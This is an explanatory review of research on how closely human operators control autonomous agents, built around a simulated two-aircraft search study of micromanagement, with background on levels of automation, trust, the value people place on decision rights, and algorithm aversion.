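# How closely people control autonomous agents, and whether micromanagement hurts performance

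## What does it mean to control an agent more or less closely?

An autonomous agent is a robot, vehicle or program that can choose its own actions to reach a goal. Usually a person, called the operator, can also give it commands. In many systems the operator can choose whether to command every movement, give a general instruction now and then, or give no commands at all. The control level is how much of the agent's behaviour the operator decides. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people and equipment work together, have argued since the 1970s about which level suits which task.

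According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), research on automation levels has mainly tried to reduce "out-of-the-loop" problems, in which a person who only monitors a machine loses track of events and copes badly when the machine fails. Micromanagement is the opposite complaint, that the operator commands so finely or so often that other work suffers. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025), 60 people each flew a simulated search aircraft alongside a second one that an agent flew. How closely participants controlled the agent made no significant difference to the team's score, yet seven of them commanded it so much that they neglected their own aircraft. Whether those two findings conflict depends partly on what "closely" means, and people use the word in several ways.

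### Four commands to one drone

The operator of a drone searching a square area for hidden vehicles could tell it to turn left now, or click on a map to send it to that point, called a waypoint. A more general command would be to search the north-east quadrant, and an even more general one would be to find the vehicles.

Each command leaves the drone more to decide than the one before. To follow "turn left now", it only has to work its own controls. Given a waypoint, it must also hold a course in the wind and notice when it has arrived. Given a quadrant, it must plan a path that covers the area, and given only the goal, it must choose where to look first and when to move on. These commands differ in granularity, which the National Academies define as how specific an input the system requires. A waypoint is fine-grained, a quadrant is coarser, and a mission goal is the coarsest.

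How closely an operator controls the drone affects how many commands they must send. In a hypothetical but plausible case, the drone flies at 10 metres per second and its camera sees a strip 50 metres wide. To cover a one-square-kilometre quadrant, it must fly 20 kilometres, which takes about 33 minutes, ignoring turns. An operator who steers it with waypoints 200 metres apart sends 100 commands, one every 20 seconds, while an operator who names the quadrant sends one command for the whole flight.

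### Supervisory control

Coarse commands work only if the machine can do something sensible between them. In this arrangement, called supervisory control, a machine acts by itself while a person sets goals, watches and intervenes. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) traces the term to an analogy with human staff. A supervisor gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and then summarize the results. The more capable the staff, the less the supervisor has to get involved.

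In the strict sense of supervisory control, the computer closes a control loop by sensing the effects of its actions and correcting them without waiting for the person, as a drone does when it drifts off course and steers back. Sheridan and Hennessy also allow a looser sense, in which the computer translates a command into detailed actions without getting immediate feedback on them. The operator may be unable to tell the two apart, because everything he or she sees and does passes through the computer in both cases.

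The supervisor works in a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring how it carries out the instructions and making small adjustments, intervening where necessary, and learning something for the next plan. Monitoring and adjusting form a quick inner loop, while learning feeds back into planning only at long intervals. An intervention is any command that changes what the agent would otherwise have done. It can be very simple, as in the report's example of a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open" to stop the doors from closing.

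Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, call technology autonomous only if it makes decisions independently of human control and can adapt to situations outside its original design, whereas automation does a narrow job that someone has programmed in advance. They concede that the distinction is largely subjective. The agent in the aircraft game follows fixed rules, so on a strict reading it is automation. But it picks its own next target, and its operator has to decide whether to let it.

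### Levels of automation

The best-known attempt to put control on a scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people operate remote underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms. The book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains the motive: at the time people tended to think that a system was either automated or it was not. The scale put eight steps between those extremes. In the form that later authors usually reproduce, it runs as follows:

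1. The computer offers no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options down to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, and then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
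9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

Adjacent levels can differ a good deal in practice. At level 5, the drone proposes flying to the north-east quadrant and waits for a click, so it keeps hovering if the operator is too busy to answer. At level 6, it would go ahead without an answer.

A single number is awkward, though, for a machine that does some parts of a job alone and other parts not at all. A drone under waypoint control flies by itself but does not choose where it goes, so it is unclear whether it belongs at level 1 or level 7. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) instead rates four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic. The waypoint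 drone scores high on acting and at the bottom on deciding. If its software also marks suspicious shapes on the video, it scores fairly high on analysis as well, while the operator can still choose every destination.

Experimental evidence supports treating the functions separately. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, thirty people performed a simulated control task in which the computer took over different combinations of monitoring, generating options, choosing and implementing. People benefited most when the computer did the implementing, but only while the automation worked. When it failed, the people it had relieved of implementing recovered worse. Averaging the functions into one number would have hidden this tradeoff. The four-function model is still used. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation*, a 2026 review of tools that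 check patients' medication lists, divides the work into gathering the data, finding discrepancies and resolving them, which it matches to the model's first three functions.

The National Academies describe criticism that the levels lack scientific grounding, fix the division of labour in advance, and treat people and machines as interchangeable parts. Defenders reply that a level can change from minute to minute, and that without some scale "semi-autonomous" has no definite meaning. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with David Kaber, a defender of the levels, that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, which leaves a gap between prediction and observation. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* adds that the 1978 scale was never meant as design guidance. It seems safest to use the levels only to describe who does what, and to rely on separate evidence for their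 effect on results.

### Adjustable autonomy

A designer can fix the level of control in advance or let it change during the task. The second design is called adjustable autonomy. *Adjustable autonomy* (Mostafa, Ahmad and Mustapha, 2019) reviewed 171 papers on it. The aircraft game is an example, because participants could leave the agent on automatic, set its search priorities or send it to waypoints, and switch between these at any time.

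The operator changes the level of automation in *adaptable* automation, while the system changes it in *adaptive* automation, for instance when the operator's performance drops or a critical event occurs. The National Academies give the example of a US Air Force system that takes over a fighter aircraft when it detects an imminent crash into terrain. An operator who sets the level can prepare for the change, but may be too busy to make it when it would help most.

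Studies reveal much about how closely people *want* to control an agent only when the operator sets the level of control. When an experimenter assigns the levels, the results show how each level affects people, but not which level they would have picked.

### Finer commands, more commands, or the last word

"More control" can mean that the operator gives finer commands, gives commands more often, or keeps the authority to override the agent. These can vary independently. For example, one operator sends a drone a single waypoint, to inspect a suspicious barn, and otherwise leaves it alone, so the command is fine but rare. Another gives coarse but very frequent commands, changing the search quadrant every fifteen seconds so that the drone never finishes a sweep. A third watches the whole flight, ready to press the override button, but never presses it. Each operator could reasonably be said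 to control the drone most closely, depending on which meaning is used.

Authority is the easiest of the three to overlook, because a log of commands doesn't record it. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) describes a growing class of jobs that give operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Such an operator is in charge of the whole system and may go a shift without touching it. An operator who sends no commands may therefore still have control, whether they are watching carefully and approve of what the system is doing or have stopped paying attention.

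Granularity and frequency tend to increase together because, as in the drone arithmetic, the agent finishes a fine command sooner and then needs another. An agent that decides more for itself can usually go longer without attention. Researchers call this property neglect tolerance, and *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) discusses it for remotely operated robots. But the link between granularity and frequency is loose enough that a study should record both, since recording only one could easily miss part of the effect. The National Academies cite an experiment by Kaber and Mica Endsley in which the level of automation mainly affected how well people understood the situation, while the share of time under manual rather than automated control mainly affected their workload.

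### Measuring what control does

Researchers mostly rely on four measures, and each can miss what another catches.

The designers of an experiment decide what counts toward the task score. In the aircraft game, Bowers and colleagues awarded 10 points for each target the team identified and 5 for each weapon, and deducted 400 if the participant's own aircraft was destroyed and 300 if the agent's was. They also gave bonuses for undamaged aircraft and for finishing early. A total like this can hide a trade-off, because an operator might help the agent find more targets, lose the same number of points through damage to his or her own aircraft, and end up with an ordinary score. To see whether close control harms the operator's own duties, meaning the tasks he or she must do personally, researchers have to look at those duties separately.

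Workload is the demand that a task makes on a person. Researchers usually measure it by asking people about it. The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, is a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did, and researchers combine the ratings or compare them one by one. The questionnaire is easy to give and does not interrupt the task, but the ratings depend on memory and on what each person regards as hard. Bowers and colleagues gave it only once, after the last of four rounds, so their results cannot show which minutes of play were overwhelming.

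Utilization, the percentage of mission time in which the operator is busy with a task, can be measured without a questionnaire. If the drone operator takes 5 seconds to choose and click each waypoint, and the drone needs a new one every 20 seconds, utilization from steering alone is 25%. But thinking is hard to time, so an operator who stares at the map and worries may count as idle.

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening in the task, what it means and what is likely to come next. In Endsley's standard test for it, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers pause the task and ask the operator questions. Bowers and colleagues stopped the game after each minute of play and asked each participant a total of 48 questions, such as where the two aircraft were and how much damage each had taken. Because the answers are right or wrong, the test doesn't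 rely on operators' own opinions of how alert they were. However, the pauses interrupt the task and may give an overwhelmed operator a welcome rest. Questions about position and damage also barely measure the ability to foresee what comes next.

### The trap in "micromanagement"

Micromanagement means giving more detailed or more frequent commands than the task needs, and harming other work as a result. Because this definition includes harm, no experiment is needed to find out whether micromanagement is harmful.

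Bowers and colleagues write that their seven participants preferred a "counterproductive strategy" of micromanaging with "excessive waypoint commands", to the point of neglecting their own aircraft. They don't say how many commands count as excessive, and the neglect is part of how they describe the group. An eighth participant who sent just as many waypoints but kept her own aircraft out of trouble would probably not have been included. The seven are therefore good evidence that heavy commanding and neglect can occur together, but they don't show how often heavy commanding leads to neglect. Measuring that would require counting all the heavy commanders, including any who coped.

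Close control can be appropriate. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (2022), which describes an interface for supervising a team of exploring robots, borrows the terms "micro and macro-management" from competitive strategy games. In those games both are skills, and good players switch quickly between them. A robot with a failing subsystem may well need someone to steer it manually for the next few metres. Supervisors therefore have to find out how much control a task needs, and the amount will vary with the agent and the moment.

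Researchers should first measure how closely operators control an agent, without judging whether that control is excessive. They can use commands per minute, the share of time in each mode, and the proportion of commands that are waypoints. They can then compare all operators, whether or not they coped, and test whether those who controlled the agent most closely did worse, and at which part of the job.

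## What do people do when they can command an agent by waypoint or leave it alone?

Most people do something in between. In their aircraft game, Bowers and colleagues let participants steer the agent to any point on the map, ignore it for the whole mission, or choose a setting in the middle. The experiment compared ways of introducing people to an agent, and each participant decided how closely to control it. All three groups spent more than 70% of their time on the middle setting, where they told the agent what to look for and where, then let it fly itself. Some people went to each extreme.

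### The search task

The game is a simplified reconnaissance mission, seen from above. The two aircraft fly over a map scattered with yellow dots, each an unknown target. When an aircraft's long-range sensor reaches a target, the team learns whether it is neutral (the dot turns purple) or hostile (red). Hostile targets carry weapons, and a ring around the dot shows the weapon's range. A careful pilot can identify targets without losing any health, but identifying a weapon requires a short-range sensor, so the aircraft has to fly inside the ring and risk damage.

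Each aircraft starts a round with ten health points, and the team has four minutes to identify as many targets and weapons as it can. The agent's aircraft withstands weapons better than the participant's. Bowers and colleagues gave it this advantage because a real uncrewed aircraft would probably be smaller than a crewed one. The advantage also gives participants a reason to send the agent after weapons and identify targets themselves.

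Participants flew their own aircraft by clicking waypoints on the map, and commanded the agent through a panel of buttons. Anyone who also steered the agent by waypoint was navigating two aircraft at once. While they worked out the agent's next turn, their own aircraft kept heading for the last point they had clicked, and might pass through a ring on the way.

### Three ways to run the agent

Without waypoint commands, the agent flies to the nearest target that fits its two current search priorities, which are search type and search area. The type is either targets only or targets and weapons, and the area is either one quadrant of the map or all of it. The three modes differ in who sets these priorities.

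In Auto mode, the agent sets both priorities using two formulas that it recalculates from time to time. The first uses the agent's remaining health and the number of hostile targets nearby to determine whether it should go after weapons. The second counts the unknown targets in each quadrant and prioritizes a quadrant only if it has at least seven more than any other.

In Priorities mode, the participant sets the search type and area, and the agent still picks its own targets and route within them. In Override mode, the participant sends the agent to a waypoint or tells it to hold its position, which switches off the agent's normal path planning.

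The time an agent spends in each mode is a poor guide to how busy the participant is, because a single "hold" command can keep the agent in Override for minutes. Bowers and colleagues list the share of time in each mode among their strategy measures, but not the number of commands.

### Where participants settled

The 70% figure means people mostly made the coarse decisions themselves and left the fine ones to the agent. Some steered it directly with waypoints instead, and others sent it no commands at all in four rounds, or up to 16 minutes of play. The published results don't include the number of people who sent no commands.

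When participants sent no commands, the agent kept searching by its own rules, but they gave up an easy way to keep the two aircraft from chasing the same targets. Most participants did this by sending the agent to search one half of the map while they searched the other. The less common strategy, searching together in close formation, tended to produce low scores. Splitting the map takes only one or two coarse commands, which may be part of why the middle setting was so popular. Both high and low scorers split the map, so doing it didn't guarantee success.

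### How preparation changed control

The 60 participants formed three groups of 20, which Bowers and colleagues balanced for age, gender, gaming habits, experience with AI and general trust in technology. Each group got a different introduction to the agent:

- The comparison group heard that the agent would help search for targets and saw how to command it. They then flew a training round without it. (The experimenters call this the Control group, a confusing name when the subject is control.)
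- The Documentation group also trained without the agent, but first read six pages on how it planned its path, how it made decisions, and what it did well and badly. The document imitated a model card, the summary that developers often publish with a machine-learning model.
- The In-situ group had no document, but flew the training round with the agent and could try out commands when nothing was at stake.

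The Documentation group controlled the agent most directly, using Override more than the other groups (p = 0.031) and Auto less (p = 0.025). Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups really behaved alike. The In-situ group used Auto most, especially in the first two rounds (p = 0.014). The degrees of freedom printed beside the two Auto results can't be right for three groups of 20, but the correct ones give almost exactly the published p-values, so this looks like a typo. A more serious problem is that the experimenters ran many tests and mention no correction for doing so, which makes a p-value of 0.031 only modest evidence.

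People who had read how the agent worked didn't leave it alone more, and the interviews after the game suggest why. Eight In-situ participants said that Auto mode was effective, compared with two in the other groups combined. Six people in the Documentation and comparison groups said they had hesitated to use it, because they didn't understand it and wouldn't risk experimenting in a round that counted. Most participants found the agent's two formulas too complicated to be useful during play, and eight members of the Documentation group needed a round or two before they could use the document.

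A quiz at the end gives the same impression. One question was whether the agent would favour a quadrant with six more targets than the others, one fewer than Auto mode requires. Only 45% of the Documentation group, 47% of the In-situ group and 30% of the comparison group answered correctly. Across all three questions, the groups' scores did not differ significantly.

People did not become more hands-off with experience either. In the last two rounds, the Documentation and In-situ groups used Auto less and the other two modes more. The change was clearest in the In-situ group, though even there it only just reached the usual significance threshold (p = 0.05), and the comparison group showed no change. People who knew the agent better may have found more uses for commanding it. This is more likely than the later maps calling for more commands, because everyone played the same four maps, so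 the comparison group should then have sent more commands too.

One of those uses was to move risk onto the sturdier aircraft. The two prepared groups were more likely than the comparison group to send the agent after weapons (p = 0.021), though the comparison group began doing so in later rounds. Thirteen participants said in interviews that it helped to know the agent's strengths and weaknesses. Participants sensibly used that knowledge to control the agent more closely, giving it the weapons to identify and using quadrants and waypoints to route it more efficiently.

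### Similar averages, different styles of play

None of this moved the average score much.

| Group | Introduction to the agent | Use of modes | Mean round score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Commands only | No change between early and late rounds | 1275 | 236 |
| Documentation | Six-page document | Most Override, least Auto | 1287 | 140 |
| In-situ | Training round with the agent | Most Auto | 1295 | 253 |

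The best and worst averages differ by 20 points, the value of two targets. Bowers and colleagues predicted that the two prepared groups would score higher, but report that this prediction failed. Information during a mission may help more than information before it. In a multi-agent surveillance experiment, greater transparency about the agents improved performance, according to the abstract in Georgia Tech's *PhD Defense by Richard Agbeyibor*, from the same laboratory.

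The eight-point gap between the group that used Override most and the group that used Auto most is weak evidence about the effect of control level. Every group spent most of its time in Priorities mode, so the groups differed only modestly in how they controlled the agent. They also differed in what they knew about it.

The standard deviations are more revealing than the means, although they did not differ significantly (p = 0.184). Many people in the Documentation group left the weapons entirely to the agent and kept their own aircraft out of danger. These players typically scored about 1300 points, 600 for identifying all the targets and 700 for an undamaged aircraft.

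To do much better, a team had to finish early, which earned 15 points for every second left on the clock. The largest bonus was 1260 points, for finishing 84 seconds early. But a round ended early only if the team had identified every target and every weapon, and the agent could not identify all the weapons in time by itself, so the participant had to fly into some of the rings too. Many who tried lost more points to damage than they gained in time, while the best players collected both bonuses. The top 20% of participants also received a 25% bonus on their pay, and a safe score of 1300 might not have been enough to earn it.

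### What it costs to neglect your own aircraft

The scoring rules penalize the kind of neglect that the seven micromanagers fell into. Each health point left on the participant's aircraft at the end of a round is worth 70 points, and each target is worth 10. A participant who loses five health points while busy with the agent loses 350 points, the value of 35 targets. If all the targets together are worth 600 points, the map has 60 targets, so 35 is more than half of them.

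Losing the aircraft altogether is much worse. The team forfeits the whole health bonus of 700 points and incurs a 400-point penalty, so it scores 1100 points less than it would have with an undamaged aircraft. Identifying every target on the map would recover only 600 of those points. Each of the first nine health points lost lowers the score by 70, but losing the tenth lowers it by 470 because it also triggers the penalty.

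The agent's aircraft matters less to the score than the participant's own, so a participant who watches over the agent and forgets their own aircraft is protecting the wrong one. Losing the agent's aircraft deducts 300 points, but lesser damage to it seems to have no direct effect on the score, because the health bonus depends on the participant's aircraft.

Steering an agent by waypoint can make up for the points lost to damage if the route clears the map soon enough. Each second saved is worth 15 points, so finishing 24 seconds early more than offsets five lost health points. Extra targets are unlikely to make up the loss, because offsetting one health point takes seven of them and cautious teams were already finding all 60. Weapons are worth only 5 points each, so it takes 14 to offset one health point.

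Close control could therefore turn out very well or very badly. For example, two participants might both steer the agent constantly, find all 60 targets and lose five health points. Each would have 950 points, not counting those for weapons. The first runs out of time with a few weapons unidentified and stays at 950, while the second clears the map 47 seconds early and gets a time bonus that brings the score to 1655. Their average is just over 1300, about the same as two cautious players would get by setting priorities and staying out of the rings. Anyone who compared only the averages would conclude that control level made no difference, even though close control lowered one participant's score by 350 points and raised the other's by about as much. These scores are invented, but they follow from the published rules and stay within the range of time bonuses that participants earned.

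### How much does the null result prove?

Bowers and colleagues report in one sentence that control level had no significant effect on score. They give no correlation, p-value or margin of error, and don't say whether they measured control by time in Override, number of commands or something else. Without these details, it is hard to tell whether control level had no effect or the experiment was too small to detect one.

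With 60 people, the second possibility is a serious one. A standard power calculation shows that a study of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.35 or stronger, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Scores within the groups had a spread of about 215 points. If overall scores varied by that much, a correlation of 0.35 would mean a difference of about 75 points, or slightly more than one health point per round, between someone with an average level of control and someone one standard deviation above it. The experiment could easily have missed a smaller effect, so it provides some evidence against a large, steady effect of control on score but very little against a modest one.

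A correlation also measures only whether scores rise or fall steadily as control increases. It could be close to zero if people who never commanded the agent and people who commanded it constantly both did somewhat badly, while people in the middle did well. This pattern is quite plausible, since the seven micromanagers often damaged their aircraft or failed the round.

The published results don't compare the seven directly with the other 53. That comparison would help, but it could easily miss a small difference. With groups of such unequal size, the difference would need to be roughly 240 points, or about three and a half health points, to have an 80% chance of being detected.

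Participants also chose their own control level, so those who steered the agent may have been the ones who were good at it. Their skill could have offset a loss in performance that steering would have caused for others. An experimenter would have to assign the levels to rule this out. Some other gaps would be easier to fill, because Bowers and colleagues have published their code and data. If the logs include individual commands, anyone could count them and plot the counts against score and damage.

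### The seven micromanagers

Seven people out of 60 is about 12%, but the sample is small, so the true rate among similar people could reasonably be anywhere from 6% to 22%. The behaviour is probably not specific to this game. Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues saw a few people continuously override the automated pilot's search pattern in an earlier flight-simulator study with 28 participants (*Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*).

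According to Bowers and colleagues, the seven often became overwhelmed, took substantial damage to their own aircraft or even failed the round. The game can record damage and failed rounds, but the only evidence that the seven were overwhelmed is the experimenters' description. The one workload questionnaire does little to confirm this, because the results compare its ratings by type of introduction, not by control level.

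The reported ratings don't suggest a simple link between close control and strain. The In-situ group used Auto the most but reported significantly more effort and frustration than the others. Frustration also rose with damage to both aircraft, with finishing early, and with how many of the weapons the participant, rather than the agent, identified. People seem to have been most frustrated when they took on the dangerous work themselves. That could apply to someone who micromanaged the agent and neglected their own aircraft, but also to someone who rarely commanded the agent and flew into one ring after another.

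It is also unclear whether the heavy commanding led to the damage or followed it. The natural reading is that the seven sent too many waypoints, stopped watching their own aircraft and got hit, but the damage may have come first. A participant who made an early mistake and was down to two health points could lose 70 points on the next hit and 470 on the one after that. The agent's aircraft is sturdier, and losing it takes away fewer points, so it would be quite reasonable to leave one's own aircraft somewhere safe and steer the agent around the remaining weapons by hand. On a recording, this could look like neglecting one's own aircraft because of heavy commanding. A participant might also fall behind, panic and start clicking. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would need to check whether bursts of waypoints came before or after the damage.

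Bowers and colleagues take how the seven fared as a sign that the game is complex enough to discourage micromanagement. Micromanaging may well hurt performance, but the published results don't show whether the seven did less of it as the rounds went on. Among the prepared groups as a whole, the use of Override went up. Moderate use of waypoints isn't micromanagement, but nothing here suggests that people were learning to leave the agent alone.

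### The players and the agent

The 60 participants were students and faculty at one university, aged 18 to 39. The experimenters admitted only people who played video games for at least an hour a week or had done so in the past, and 55 reported more than five hours a week, now or previously. Many games reward the skill this task needs, directing one unit while keeping track of another. People without that practice might become overwhelmed at a lower rate of commands, but they might also be less inclined to try steering two aircraft at once, so it's unclear whether a more typical group would contain more micromanagers or fewer.

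The agent matters at least as much. Its fixed rule of flying to the nearest suitable target is short-sighted, because it can lead an aircraft into a corner and leave it with a long flight back. A person looking at the whole map could often see a better route, so a well-placed waypoint could help. If the agent had planned its whole route well, participants would have gained less by steering it and lost just as much by neglecting their own aircraft. The people who sent it no commands in four rounds might have been the ones who did badly if the agent had often got stuck.

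## Why do some operators command more than others?

The agent's short-sighted routes gave everyone in the aircraft game the same reason to send waypoints, but only some people acted on it. Bowers and colleagues want to find the root cause of the micromanagement and suggest looking for a link with personality. An operator may also command more because they trust their own steering more than the agent's, like making decisions, have just seen the agent make a mistake, or feel that the moment is too important to hand over. Some of these causes would make one person consistently command more than another, while others would make the same person command more at certain moments.

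### Trust in the machine and confidence in oneself

The explanation with the longest record of experiments is that operators compare how well they think the machine will do the job with how well they think they would do it by hand. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments on a simulated pasteurization plant, where operators could use three automatic controllers or do the work manually. Lee introduced faults, asked operators to rate their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control, and recorded which kind of control they used.

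A fault lowered operators' trust in the controller over several trials, not only the one where it happened. But whether they took over also depended on their confidence in themselves. They leaned towards manual control when they trusted the controller little and themselves a lot, and towards automatic control when their self-confidence was low. Suppose two operators both rate their trust in a pump controller at 6 out of 10. One rates her own skill at 8 and runs the pump by hand, while the other rates his at 4 and leaves the controller on.

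A statistical model built on trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of the three controllers. The next experiment replicated this with different faults. These figures are very large for a study of behaviour, but trust and self-confidence account for only part of this variance. Individual bias is a lasting preference for manual or automatic control, whatever the operator currently believes. The time-series model also uses earlier trials to predict later ones, and someone who ran the pump by hand last time will probably do so again.

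Trust and use also reinforce each other, which could push operators to extremes. An operator who takes over a pump from its controller gets no new evidence that the controller works, so trust has little chance to recover. Another operator who starts out slightly more trusting leaves the controller on, sees it succeed and trusts it more. A small initial difference can end with one person using only manual control and the other only automatic. The aircraft game also limits what operators see, because a waypoint command switches off the agent's own path planning. A participant who steered from the first minute would never have seen how the agent flew by itself, and several people did avoid Auto mode because they didn't understand it.

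People can also persist with manual control when it is plainly failing. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) examined what operators of a simulated pasteurization plant did before severe accidents. Operators switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible, but very few switched to automatic when disturbances made manual control difficult, even when staying in manual led to a catastrophic failure. Effort doesn't explain this, because engaging the automation took the same number of keystrokes as a manual command. Lee and Moray conclude that operators were biased towards persisting with manual control.

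Of all the findings on why people take control, this one is closest to what the seven micromanagers did. They too could return an agent to Auto with a single command, so the effort probably didn't stop them. However, the plant operators failed at the task they were controlling by hand, whereas the seven got into trouble with a different aircraft that they had stopped watching.

People seem to overrate themselves when they compare their ability with a machine's. In Liu, Fuld and Wickens (1993), people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. Experience with automation may narrow this gap. Victor Riley found in 1996 that pilots, who were used to automation, were less self-confident than students and handed over more tasks.

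Nearly all the participants in the aircraft game were experienced video-game players who had never used this agent. They had good reason to trust their own steering and little reason to trust the agent's. That could easily have led them to give more commands overall, but it applied to almost everyone, so it doesn't explain why seven people gave so many more than the rest.

### Deciding for its own sake

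Some people may send commands simply because they like being the one who decides. Economists can distinguish this preference from the hope of a better result by checking whether people will give up money to keep control of a decision.

In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) let participants either keep the right to choose a project or delegate it to a partner. Many kept it even though they would have earned more by delegating. But they might have distrusted the partner or misjudged the odds. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, developed a method that deals with those objections, in two steps:

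1. They found the point at which each participant was indifferent between keeping a decision and delegating it. At that point, each option amounted to a gamble with certain chances and payoffs.
2. They then offered the same two gambles with no decision attached, and measured how much guaranteed money each was worth to the participant.

If deciding had no value of its own, the two gambles should have been worth the same. For the large majority of participants, the gamble that came with delegation was worth more, by about 17% on average. A typical participant would have valued keeping a decision worth 100 the same as delegating one worth 117, so the right to decide must have been worth 17.

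In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) gave participants a simpler choice between betting on themselves and betting on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Given their beliefs about their own and their partner's chances, participants would have earned most by betting on themselves 56.4% of the time, but they did so 64.9% of the time. On average, they were willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings from the bets to stay in control.

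A participant in the aircraft game who sacrificed as much for control as people did in the economic experiments would give up roughly 100 to 190 points of an average round score, or between one and a half and three health points. This is only a rough estimate, because betting on a quiz is very different from flying. It suggests that an ordinary taste for control could explain some extra damage, but not the loss of the whole aircraft, which takes 1100 points off the score. To explain that loss, the participant's taste for control would have to be far stronger than average, or they would have to be unaware of what they were giving up. People in the economic experiments could compare the options calmly, but a participant busy with waypoints may not have noticed the damage until it was too late.

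According to Ferreira, in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, people in France and Japan both valued control for its own sake. The experiments separated the desires for power, for independence from others, and for self-reliance, and only self-reliance had a significant effect. An operator can hardly enjoy power over a search routine as they might over a colleague, but wanting the result to depend on one's own actions makes as much sense with software as with people. It is conjecture that this motive carries over to autonomous agents, since the alternative to deciding in these experiments was to leave things to another person or to chance.

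Responsibility may add to the effect. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) let people delegate control of a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they thought was another operator, though the same controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust was more closely related to delegation when people thought they were dealing with a machine. One possible reason is that people feel they share responsibility with a human partner but bear all the blame with a machine, which would give them a reason to keep control themselves.

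In contrast, *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human–Robot Teams* (Gombolay and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which people preferred to cede authority to a robot. Participants did assembly work with a human assistant and a robot, and the experiment varied who decided which of them did what. The robot allocated the tasks more efficiently than people did.

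The two sets of results can both be right. Someone who would pay 17% to decide should still hand over a decision that a robot makes far better, especially when the benefit is easy to see. The participants were also handing over scheduling, which is tedious and which computers do well, and they kept doing their own share of the assembly. In a further analysis, participants who allocated the work themselves on a team with a robot took on a disproportionate amount of it. So a person may gladly let a robot make the plan but be reluctant to let it do the work. In the aircraft game, such a person would let the agent choose its quadrant but want to fly it there themselves.

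Ceding authority can also have drawbacks that satisfaction ratings don't capture. Nakahashi and Yamada (2021), in *Balancing Performance and Human Autonomy with Implicit Guidance Agent*, cite later work by Gombolay's group in which people's situation awareness fell when the robot decided who did what. Their own experiment examined the feeling of losing control, and had 100 adults in Japan chase targets through a maze with three kinds of agent. One went along with the person's choice of target, one explicitly pointed out the best target, and one moved in a way that let the person work out which target was best. The third agent steered people to better targets while letting them feel they had kept their autonomy.

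People therefore seem to care how a machine influences them as well as how much. But participants in the maze moved only their own piece and couldn't command the agent, so the experiment can't show whether people who feel controlled respond by commanding more.

### After the machine makes a mistake

An operator might also take over because the agent has just made a stupid mistake. The best-known research on this is about forecasting. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to choose between an algorithm's forecasts and a person's, often their own. People who had seen the algorithm make forecasts, including some wrong ones, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human forecaster. They seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more readily than a machine's.

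Three years later, the same researchers described a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). People were considerably more likely to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and their forecasts improved as a result. Letting people change a forecast by a few points on a hundred-point scale worked about as well as letting them change it by more. The researchers concluded that people wanted some control over the outcome but didn't especially want more.

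That conclusion fits most players in the aircraft game fairly well. They set the agent's priorities and let it fly itself, which gave them a say without much work. But the conclusion makes the micromanagers harder to explain. If a little influence satisfies people, algorithm aversion should lead them to make occasional corrections, not to issue a stream of waypoints. People in the forecasting tasks also had nothing else to do, so they could adjust a forecast without neglecting other work.

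Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, so aversion isn't universal either. The effect weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, or when they were expert forecasters. Operators who consider themselves good at the game are in both situations when they steer an agent, so their preference for the machine may well be weak from the start.

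Dietvorst and colleagues' participants could see who had made which error, which is much harder in a complex game. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, analysed 26 people playing a naval battle game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, each adviser recommended how many aircraft to send to its region, and the player decided. The final score came only at the end, after a series of decisions.

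Players changed their strategy more after a bad game than after a good one. They often failed to identify the decisions that had caused the bad result and tended to blame one of the advisers, so their next changes had little to do with what had gone wrong. The cause was hard to identify partly because the advisers did vary in quality. Parakh and Feigh used poorly trained advisers in the easy games and well-trained ones in the rest.

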